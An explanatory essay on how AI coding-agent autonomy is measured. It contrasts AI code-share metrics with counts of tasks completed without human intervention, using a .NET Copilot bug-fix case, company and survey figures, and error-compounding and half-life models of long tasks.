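# Measuring AI autonomy by completed work instead of lines and tokens generated

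## Agents, pull requests and the parts of an autonomy measure

Measuring an AI system's autonomy means estimating how much work it can complete without human help. Most attempts concern software, where AI systems already write much of the new code and nearly every change leaves a record. Some measures count the tokens, characters or lines that a model generated. Others count finished jobs, such as a repaired bug or a delivered client project, and the human help each one took. The two kinds of measure can give very different results for the same system, because a model can write nearly every line of a program while people still decide what to build, catch the mistakes and finish what it left undone.

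### From a bug report to a merged fix

In January 2026 a developer at Microsoft reported a fault in .NET, the company's platform for building software. The fault was in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as plain text. The decoder should skip spaces, but it counted them when checking whether the result would fit in the memory set aside for it. For example, the text "zA==" with spaces around it decodes to a single byte. The decoder worked when given room for five bytes, but reported that the destination was too short when given room for exactly one.

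A few minutes later a colleague, Stephen Toub of Microsoft, assigned the report to GitHub Copilot's coding agent. He describes this in a March 2026 account of ten months' work with the tool. An agent here is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal, such as reading files, editing them, running programs, looking at the errors and trying again. GitHub says its agent plans the work, opens a pull request (a packaged set of code changes submitted for review), writes the code, runs the tests and then asks a person to review the result.

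The resulting pull request, GitHub's *Fix Base64{Url} incorrectly handling small destinations when inputs contain whitespace* (2026), explains that the decoder gave up before reaching a later routine that strips out spaces and checks the size again. The agent's fix lets the decoder reach that routine. The agent also added cases to the test suite, the automated checks a project runs to confirm that its software still works as intended, and requested a review about ten minutes after its first batch of code. Reviewers wanted more tests, so the agent added cases for spaces in the middle of the text, for a related decoder that shares the same code, and for input made only of spaces. The next day a developer merged the pull request, accepting it into the codebase.

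The developer who had reported the bug then noticed other variations of it, reopened the report and opened a second pull request. Toub writes that the agent's fix was correct and stayed unchanged, but that the agent had not looked beyond the reported case.

The agent did not finish the job entirely alone, because the reviewers' requests were interventions, meaning human corrections, redirections or takeovers between the first instruction and the finished result. The requests were mild, though, and human programmers get similar ones every day.

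### What there is to count

The smallest unit to count is the token, a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. The next is the line of code. The repository that holds the core of .NET has about 14 million lines and 187 million tokens by Toub's count, or about 13 tokens per line. The pull request is larger, and the agent's merged pull requests in that repository changed 237 lines on average. The task comes next, in this case repairing the decoder, and may need several pull requests or none. A project is larger still, such as taking a new software library from specification to release. The largest unit is the job role, which covers everything an employer pays a person to do.

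Token and line counts are fragment measures, which count pieces of output whether or not the job gets finished. A task or project is a unit of work, with its own goal and test of completion. A pull request falls between a fragment and a unit of work. It usually covers one job, but the Base64 bug took two pull requests.

Moving up this ladder can change which task counts as larger. In another case Toub describes, the agent found a subtle fault in .NET's text-matching engine and fixed it with one line plus tests. He estimates that finding the fault by hand would have taken him hours, maybe a day. The agent also removed obsolete markers from 112 files, adding 316 lines and deleting 2,404, which he estimates would have taken a couple of hours by hand. The cleanup changed hundreds of times as many lines as the fix, or more, but would probably have taken a person less time.

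The highest level of autonomy is just as hard to measure. All 19 pull requests that Toub submitted to the core .NET repository in December 2025 came from the agent, so by that count it did all of his work there that month. He points out that such counts leave out design reviews, planning and support for the team, which make up a good part of his job.

### From accepted suggestions to whole changes

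Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* describes how, a few years ago, AI in programming mostly meant autocomplete. The tool proposed the next few words or lines, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them. Counting accepted suggestions made more sense then, because AI tools produced only fragments of code and the programmer either accepted each one or didn't.

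*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared several usage measures for GitHub Copilot with how productive users said they felt. The share of suggestions that users accepted tracked reported productivity better than measures of how much of the accepted text persisted. The paper explained that "coding is not typing", because a suggestion can help even if the programmer then rewrites it.

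Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and GitHub's Copilot agent and OpenAI's Codex agent followed in May. A person could now give an agent a written request and get back a pull request. By early 2026, Michael Truell of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, was describing developers whose agents write almost all of their code. In *The third era of AI software development*, he explains that these developers spend their time breaking down problems, reviewing results and giving feedback. Their code share, the fraction of new code attributed to AI, is already near its maximum, so it can hardly rise further, however much of the remaining work the agents take on.

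Programmers distrusted line counts long before AI agents wrote code. *It's striking so quickly the industry forgets* (2025), a blog post, repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1988 remark that lines of code should be counted as "lines spent", because someone has to maintain every one of them. *Beware of Counting Loc*, a column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, calls lines of code by far the most common measure of a program's size and looks for a way to measure the knowledge a system contains instead. The old complaint was about code written by people, but it also applies to agents' work. The .NET cleanup, for example, was useful because it left less code behind.

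### Four choices behind every figure

Measuring autonomy requires deciding what to count, what total to compare it with, what counts as done, and how much human help to allow. The Base64 fix gives a different result under almost every combination of these choices.

The agent's result depends on the unit counted. If the unit is lines, the agent wrote essentially all of the first pull request, according to Toub. If it is pull requests, the agent got one merged. If it is tasks, the result is doubtful, because the report had to be reopened.

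The total used to calculate a percentage matters as much. For the bug, the agent produced the only pull request merged by January 16, but one of the two eventually opened. Over the ten months, 535 of the agent's pull requests in the core .NET repository were merged. That is 67.9% of its 788 pull requests that were no longer open when Toub gathered his data, 61% of the 878 it opened, and 11% of all pull requests merged there in the period. Only the last percentage relates to the agent's share of the repository's work, and it overstates that share because, by Toub's account, the agent tends to get narrower tasks than people do.

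A change of total can even reverse a trend. Cursor's *Insights Lab* reports that in June 2026 about a third of its users' one-message conversations with cloud agents led to a pull request, against more than four in five of the conversations with 12 or more turns. The share of those pull requests that merged fell from 67% to 59%. Per pull request, then, the longer conversations did worse. Per conversation they did about twice as well: multiplying the figures gives roughly 22% ending in a merge for the short ones and 47% or more for the long ones. (The long ones also contained more human messages, so whether they involved more autonomy is another matter.)

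An autonomy measure also includes a completion criterion, a rule for when a unit of work counts as done. The Base64 job was done within minutes if passing the agent's own tests is enough, and the next day if a merge is required. It was never done if the bug has to stay fixed.

To estimate how often merges are premature, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed agents' merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days. They looked for later pull requests that carried a bug-fix label and touched the same files, then used human annotators and a language model to check whether each one repaired the earlier change. They found a possible repair for 22.9% of the agents' merges and a confirmed one for 4.5%. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed repair were 1.62 times those for human merges, though with a wide margin of error (1.10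 to 2.39). Developers revert merges outright even less often. In the core .NET repository, they reverted 0.6% of the agent's merges and 0.8% of the rest. Both counts might exclude the second Base64 pull request, since it left the agent's change alone and dealt with cases the change had missed.

Merging can also be too strict a test of success. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and nobody had left a discernible reason for the remaining third. Toub closed one pull request because the agent's work had shown him that the supposed bug was deliberate behaviour. He thinks this saved him several hours, but the pull request was counted as a failure.

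The allowance for help moves the figures most. Toub defines human intervention narrowly, as code that a person adds directly to the agent's pull request. On that definition the Base64 fix had none. If a reviewer's request for more tests also counts, as it does under the broader definition given earlier, the fix was not an unaided completion, a unit of work that meets its completion criterion with no intervention. Dividing Toub's counts by the 788 pull requests that were no longer open shows how far the definition reaches:

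| Help allowed before the merge | Merged pull requests | Share of the 788 |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including code written by people | 535 | 67.9% |
| Comments, but no code from people | 255 | 32.4% |
| Comments, but no further code from anyone after the first | 158 | 20.1% |
| No human comment at all | 62 | 7.9% |

(The last two rows leave out six merged pull requests with incomplete histories.)

The bottom row would be a harsh standard for human authors too. People other than the author added code to 10.3% of the human-written pull requests merged in the same repository, and the median one drew seven comments, compared with ten for the agent's. A sensible comparison is with the help a competent colleague gets, and the agent still needed much more. People added code to 52.3% of its merged pull requests, about five times the human rate. The tasks differed, though, and Toub notes that reviewers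 often stepped in because typing a fix was quicker than explaining it.

### Capability, delegation and autonomy

The word "autonomy" is often used for three separate things. Capability is what a system can finish in a test. Delegation is what people hand over to it. Autonomy, as used here, is how far the system gets on a job without help.

The lack of a standard definition of "agent", noted by Lassiter and Bent in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also adds to the confusion. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which requires both success and independence, so a system that needs constant correction would not qualify. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only that an AI system have tools with which it can act. That definition is the better starting point for measurement because it leaves open how much the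 system does by itself.

An agent's autonomy can differ from its capability because someone designs the arrangement in which it works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It sorts designs by the user's role, from operator, who plans and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer. By this definition, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a weak one that runs simple calculations in the background all day has a lot. An intervention count records what happened during the work rather than how the agent was designed to operate, but the design limits what the count can show. An agent that must ask permission at each step will never complete a task unaided, however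 good it is.

The amount of work an agent completes also depends on which tasks people delegate to it. Toub's team mostly kept Windows-specific code away from the agent, because it ran on Linux and could not test such code. A low count of finished Windows jobs would therefore be weak evidence of what the underlying model can do. The setup also limited the agent in the team's first weeks, when it could not download the components it needed to build .NET. Only 38.1% of its pull requests merged in that period, excluding those still open. After the team changed the setup, the figure was 69%. Toub attributes most of the improvement to preparation. That is plausible for the early jump, but the later period also had better models and people who had learned which tasks to assign.

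Anthropic argues that people delegate less work to models than the models could handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its case is that, in tests of task length, its models complete jobs that would take a person hours, while nearly all uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code are far shorter. It concedes that the two are not directly comparable, because the tests involve no human interaction or real consequences, and because a faster model finishes the same job in less time. Its internal records are more relevant, and show that Claude Code's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

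A fall in interventions is a good sign only if people are still checking the work. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had given feedback that led to revisions, or had added code themselves, in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex. By that measure, Codex looks much more autonomous. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, using the same collection of pull requests, found confirmed repairs after 5.5% of Codex's merges and 3.5% of Copilot's. The difference is small and the agents worked in different repositories, so this is only a hint that some of the help Codex seemed not to need came after the merge.

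## How the share of AI-written code is counted

In late 2025 DX, a company that measures the work of software teams, described the share of code written by AI as one of the industry's most talked-about metrics and one of the hardest to measure accurately. Finished code doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a company has to log where code comes from as programmers work, trace it afterwards through the project's records, or ask the programmers. The three methods use different formulas and tend to produce different errors.

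### Characters accepted in the editor

The first method dates from the years of autocomplete. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, published the formula that the company used for its own code-completion tool. The editor logs the characters in every AI suggestion that a programmer accepts, and every character that the programmer types. Then:

code share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + typed characters)

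In June 2024 the result was 50%, so engineers accepted one character from the AI for each one they typed. (The tool's acceptance rate is a separate figure. Engineers took 37% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than three quarters of a second.)

The total excludes pasted text. If a programmer accepts 600 characters, types 400 and pastes 1,000 from elsewhere, the formula gives 60%, although the AI supplied only 30% of the new text. The main bias comes from counting characters at the moment of acceptance. If the same programmer then deletes half of the accepted characters and types 300 new ones, the formula gives 46%, although the AI supplied only 30% of the surviving text, even with the pasted text left out.

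Less than five months after Google published the 50% figure, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024). Use of AI at Google was growing quickly, so the lower number almost certainly reflects a different definition. The total probably included more than the text that engineers type and accept in an editor.

### Merged lines traced to an agent

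An agent can write whole files while nobody types anything or accepts any suggestion, so the editor's log is of little use. The alternative is the version-control record, which lists every change to a codebase. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits, and the record names an author for each one. A company marks the commits or lines that came from an agent, takes everything that merged in a given period, and divides:

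code share = merged lines attributed to AI ÷ all merged lines

In *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Fortune (2026) covered in early June, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026. A footnote defines the figure as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Commercial tools now offer similar counts to other companies. Atlassian, for example, advertises reports that show which commits and pull requests contain AI-generated code.

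The main bias in this count comes from how code is labeled. Code copied from a chat window may carry no label and then count as human work. Labeling a whole commit as AI-written can overstate the AI share by crediting the agent with lines that a person corrected before the merge. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its attribution and considers its figure conservative.

The share also depends on which lines are included in the total. Anthropic notes that the lines it cannot attribute to Claude include auto-generated code, which no person wrote by hand either. In a made-up example, Claude writes 82 of every 100 merged lines and older code-generating programs write 10. Claude's share is then 82% of all the lines but 91% of the lines written by either Claude or a person. Careful analysts remove such auto-generated code first. Epoch AI, a research group, excluded automated accounts and code imported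 wholesale from elsewhere when it studied merged pull requests in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex.

Counting whole pull requests is simpler but cruder. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That count includes unmerged pull requests and treats a five-line change the same as a five-thousand-line one.

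### Developers' own estimates

Surveys need no logs or labels. Each developer estimates a percentage, and the survey company averages the answers:

code share = sum of developers' estimated percentages ÷ number of developers

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, run from May to July 2026. They estimated how much of their previous month's code for work was "fully generated by AI agents", how much they had written with some AI assistance, and how much with none. They chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range to calculate averages of about 47%, 38% and 27%. These add up to 112%. The ranges explain some of the excess, and people's guesses may not have been consistent. JetBrains excluded only the most extreme answers, such as those whose lowest possible total exceeded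 150%. Scaled to total 100%, the averages put the agents' share at about 42%.

Surveys are vulnerable to faulty memory, and averaging the answers adds a less obvious bias because it counts every developer equally, however much code they merge. Suppose one developer on a team of two merges 1,000 lines, 90% of them from AI, and the other merges 100 lines, 10% from AI. If both answer accurately, the survey average is 50%, but AI wrote 83% of the team's lines. If heavy users of AI produce more code than their colleagues, as seems likely, surveys will give lower figures than line counts of the same developers' code.

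DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) defines AI-authored code as code that AI generates "without major human rewrites", which leaves open what counts as major. DX warns that its survey respondents may undercount the output of agents that run by themselves, and may overcount if they think using AI reflects well on them at work. It also assumes that people remember how often they gave AI a task more accurately than how much code it returned, so it treats their answers as estimates of how much coding work they delegate. If that assumption is right, the survey comes closer to measuring delegation than a line count does, but it doesn't define when delegated work counts as complete.

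DX's figures also show how unstable such averages can be. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 27.4%, up from 22% the quarter before. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), published in July, gives 34% for the same quarter. The difference between the two first-quarter figures is larger than the rise DX first reported.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) used a much looser definition, code "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, ran the survey in October 2025, and everyone surveyed had used AI at work in the past year. The reported share rises from 6% in 2023 to 65% in 2027, but respondents recalled the early values and forecast the last two.

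### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

The best-known company figure comes from Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), a statement Pichai made in April. He put AI's share of new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, but gave no formula. The table lists this figure with the others.

| Source | Date | What counts as AI's | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Lines attributed to Claude | Lines merged to production at Anthropic | More than 80% |
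| Google | April 2026 | Code "AI-generated and approved by engineers" | All new code at Google | 75% |
| DX | April–June 2026 | AI-authored code, by developers' estimates | Code of developers at more than 500 organisations | 52.7% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Code "fully generated by AI agents", by developers' estimates | Last month's code for work | About 47% |
| Sonar | October 2025 | Code "generated or significantly assisted" by AI, by developers' estimates | Code that 979 AI users committed or contributed in 2025 | 42% |

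Anthropic may be ahead of Google, and both far ahead of everyone else, but the figures in the table cannot establish that order because they depend heavily on what counts as AI-written code. The JetBrains answers, from the same people in the same month, give about 42% after rescaling when only code that agents generated in full is counted. Adding the code that developers wrote with some AI assistance gives about 76%, roughly Google's figure.

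The date of a survey also affects its result. By DX's July figures, the average share rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026, so Sonar's result was out of date within months. The populations differ too, since Sonar's sample left out everyone who had not used AI. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey for the software company New Relic, in which 67% of 200 technology managers put AI's share of their organisations' weekly code between 51% and 75%. The managers were estimating other people's work, and their figure included code that AI had "significantly refactored", or reorganised. The article concludes that averaging such percentages would not produce an industry-wide share.

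### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He did not say whose code he meant or whether throwaway scripts counted.

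In September, when the six months ended, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In an interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied that this was true on many teams but not uniformly. News articles still repeated the 90% figure. In Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Claude Code wrote most of the code but declined to give a percentage because the company was "still working on the science".

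AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined the forecast in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), just over seven months after Amodei made it. He read it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. His definition of what counts covered code from the kind of work that human employees do or might have done, probably measured by what they commit to the company's repositories. It excluded code that models produce during their own training, and probably also one-off code that is never merged.

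On that definition, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If all useful code counted, including scripts run only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He concluded that the prediction had not come true. He based the 50% estimate on private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public remarks, not on measurements.

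Greenblatt expected that reaching 90% on a reasonable definition would take nine to fifteen months from the original forecast. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. According to the same footnote, the company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Amodei's forecast therefore missed its deadline by a wide margin on merged lines, but may have been nearly right on the looser count. Greenblatt had also urged Anthropic to publish an official number and explain exactly what it included, which the footnote partly does.

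### Where the count goes wrong

Even a perfectly defined code share can mislead. The editor formula counts text that a programmer may soon rewrite. This matters a great deal when measuring how much of the work the AI finished, though less when measuring whether people find a tool helpful, as in the early Copilot study. In Sonar's survey, 95% of developers spent at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% rated that effort as moderate or substantial.

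An author who writes more lines for the same work also gets a larger share. At the companies DX studied, the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. DX calls this nearly double, though it is a 64% increase, and attributes it to AI's tendency to write more lines than people do. Pull requests may also have grown because agents were taking on bigger jobs. Greenblatt worries that AI makes low-value code easy to produce, so people generate a lot of it and the share rises while useful output barely changes.

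AI's share of code can rise sharply without people writing less, as Anthropic's figures show. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of it. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the 2024 output. Some of that remainder is auto-generated or mislabelled, and Claude's true share is above 80%, so human output may not have grown at all. But nearly all of Claude's lines added to the earlier volume rather than replacing it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) likewise found across 718 firms that higher coding productivity did not fully translate into higher software output.

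Counts of AI-written code usually leave out deletions, so a count of new lines would miss most of the .NET cleanup. Line counts also understate repairs. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic described the job by the number of fixes and the fall in errors, which are much more informative than the number of lines.

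The share of AI-written code leaves out planning and review, as Toub's count of pull requests did, because they produce no lines of code. Chandra and Tabachnyk noticed in 2024 that with AI suggestions "the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer". By 2026 one Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. AI's share of that person's code is 100% by any formula, whether they checked every change or hardly looked. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told NPR in 2025 that AI might well write a high percentage of code without reducing the number of people needed, because "our job is not to type code into a computer".

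### Reasons to inflate the figure

Managers can turn the share of AI-written code into a target. Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). An engineer at Amazon told NPR that management encouraged staff to use AI in every part of their work, even where there was no reason to. Amazon replied that it does not mandate AI use. Others described pressure to please their superiors by making up work that appeared to use AI. One AI start-up reportedly fired two engineers for not using a coding tool enough.

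An employee under that kind of pressure can raise the share of AI-written code without getting more done, for example by having an agent make edits that would have been quicker by hand. Greenblatt points to a more innocent version at AI companies, where staff use the models as much as possible to test the product and learn what the models can do. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for raising the share, but its staff still have reason to use the models heavily for testing and learning.

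The companies also have an interest in reporting high figures. Google announced its 75% at an event for cloud customers, while describing itself as the first customer for its own technology. Greenblatt notes that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. These incentives are a good reason to give more weight to a figure with a written definition, like Anthropic's, than to a remark in an interview. They don't show that either company's number is false, and the evidence that employees pad their figures is anecdotal.

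### What the measure is good for

Companies still use code share because, once they have set up the logs or labels, they can recalculate it every day with little effort, whereas judging whether jobs are finished takes tests, reviewers and time. Greenblatt criticizes the measure but thinks the AI-written share of merged lines has some predictive value and may be worth tracking, because it is easier to measure than the total speed-up.

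The share of AI-written code is most useful for showing adoption. Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's release and passed 80% within about 15 months after it. Flaws in the labels could not plausibly produce a change that large. Surveys can also show where adoption is uneven, if everyone answers the same question. JetBrains found that 32–35% of developers in East Asia generated more than 80% of their code with agents, compared with around 16% in Europe and the UK. Developers who worked mainly in C and C++ wrote 38% of their code by hand, compared with an overall average of 27%.

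The share of AI-written code becomes a less useful measure as it approaches 100%. Anthropic's two figures, more than 80% of merged lines and 90% or more of all code, differ by roughly ten points because they use different definitions, and the figure with the looser definition can rise by at most ten more points. From there on, a change in what is counted could move the figure as much as any change in what the agents do.

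Google seems to have reached a similar view. Pichai's July remarks to investors included no new figure for the share of code written by AI (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). He said instead that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year job in three months. By October he was saying that the AI-written percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, according to Fraga (2026), *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. The Chrome project is weak evidence about the whole company because it was hand-picked and still unfinished when Pichai described it, but it is at least a unit of work that Google will either complete or not.

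## Why a high share of lines can mean few finished tasks

A single human correction stops a job from counting as an unaided completion, even if it is only a few lines long and barely changes the AI's share of the code.

### Ten pull requests

Suppose a team merges ten pull requests totaling 2,000 lines. An AI agent writes 1,900 of the lines, and people write the other 100, spread over eight of the pull requests. Nobody intervenes in the remaining two. The agent wrote 95% of the lines but completed only two of the ten pull requests (20%) unaided.

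Now suppose the two untouched pull requests were small jobs that would have taken a skilled person 15 minutes each, while the other eight would have taken four hours each. The whole batch comes to 32.5 hours of human work, and the agent did half an hour of it unaided, or about 1.5%. This is the time-weighted share of work completed unaided:

time-weighted share = total human time for the jobs completed unaided ÷ total human time for all the jobs

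If the two jobs completed unaided had been the four-hour ones and the other eight had been the 15-minute ones, the time-weighted share would have been 80%. The code share and the 20% of jobs completed unaided would have stayed the same.

An agent can also complete a large share of the units while writing a small share of the lines. If an agent makes nine 10-line changes alone and a person makes one 900-line change, the agent has written 9% of the lines and completed 90% of the units. Weighting the units by time would probably lower the agent's share. If each small change counts as 15 minutes and the large one as two eight-hour days, the agent's share is 12%.

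The time-weighted share measures how much of the work needed nobody to step in, so it is a poor measure of how much labour the agent saved. In the first example the share is 1.5%, but people might have spent only 15 minutes correcting each of the eight larger jobs. That is two hours, plus reviewing, on work that would have taken them 32.5 hours by hand.

### How small error rates add up

The ten pull requests are invented, but there is a general reason to expect results like theirs. Most jobs take many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If a job has n necessary steps, each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and nothing gets repaired, then the chance that the whole job succeeds is p multiplied by itself n times:

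success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step job without an error. If a person watches the agent and fixes each error as it happens, the agent still gets 99% of the steps right, but about 63% of the jobs need at least one intervention.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a job can have before its success rate falls to s. With per-step reliability p, the limit is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore allows a job ten times as long.

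The formula gives unrealistic results if every line counts as a step. If people had to write 5% of lines, scattered at random, a 200-line pull request would have about one chance in 29,000 of needing no human line. But corrections are not scattered at random. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a paper about long text outputs, argues that errors occur mostly in a small fraction of "key tokens", while the error rate of the rest approaches zero. If code is similar, n should count only the decisions that can make a job fail, and nobody can tell how many there were from the finished code.

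### Errors that get fixed without help

Agents do repair some of their mistakes. If an agent fixes a fraction c of its errors before they do any damage, the chance of success becomes:

success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

| Share of errors the agent fixes | Success over 100 steps, at 99% per step |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Fixing nine errors in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many.

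Delay makes this worse, because an unnoticed error can spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond saving. It assumes that at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of passing beyond saving. If the agent never recovers from errors, only about 10% of runs can still be saved after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about 60% can. The probabilities are assumed rather than measured, but the results show how strongly the outcome can depend on recovery.

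Measured recovery rates vary widely by type of task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. The agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The figure was 72% for software engineering but 19% for computer use, which here meant tasks in a command-line terminal. In the 100-step job, where 63% of runs contain an error, a 72% recovery rate would raise total success from 37% to 82%, while a 19% rate would raise it to 49%.

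Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Failing tests and error messages reveal mistakes that a programming agent's own reasoning misses. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, likewise reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve accuracy. The value of c therefore depends partly on the agent's working environment, and the same model will probably finish more jobs unaided in a codebase with thorough tests.

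Repeating each step and taking a vote can also remove errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this method to complete a job that would almost certainly fail at an ordinary error rate. Voting works when wrong answers are random, because they rarely agree. *LEAD* (2026) found that extra votes did not help on the hard steps of a checkers puzzle, where the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

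### The half-life model

Counting steps is awkward, because people can divide the same job into ten steps or a thousand. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures length by how long a person would need. He assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute of that human time, which produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

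Suppose h is 16 hours, so the agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take two working days. That is about as far as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, can measure reliably with its current tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At that value, the model predicts 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% success only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

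### Do errors arrive independently and at a constant rate?

The independence assumption is plainly wrong for the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Hard tasks that produce many errors in a row may explain some of this clustering, but it matters whatever its cause. The two rates imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. The software runs averaged 28 steps. At that length, 25% of runs would have no mistakes if errors were independent, compared with 43% when they cluster. Treating errors as independent can therefore make an agent look worse than it is.

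Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors cause further errors. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, so the models needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but even the best in that test fell below 50% within 15 turns. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the researchers planted more wrong answers in the conversation history, and larger models were just as vulnerable to this.

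Models trained to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% success, which under the simple formula implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These results are from 2025, so current agents may not be vulnerable to their past errors. The task also doesn't allow for false starts or alternative plans, which are common in real projects.

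A good fit does not prove that the failure rate is constant either. Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine older models on artificial tasks and found that the pⁿ curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

Other evidence suggests that runs often go wrong early. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, and the median origin was 18% of the way through. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they recorded the earliest relevant fault, and the first of several errors tends to come early even when errors occur at a constant rate. But a bad plan at the start is a different kind of failure from a slip at step 80, and a single error rate per minute cannot describe both.

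Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, revised his own model in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had persuaded him that the failure rate probably declines as a task proceeds. The revised curve is success = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k = 1 gives the original model and a lower k means a declining rate. He put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The change hardly matters near the half-life but is drastic for short tasks:

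| Success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 hours | 51 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

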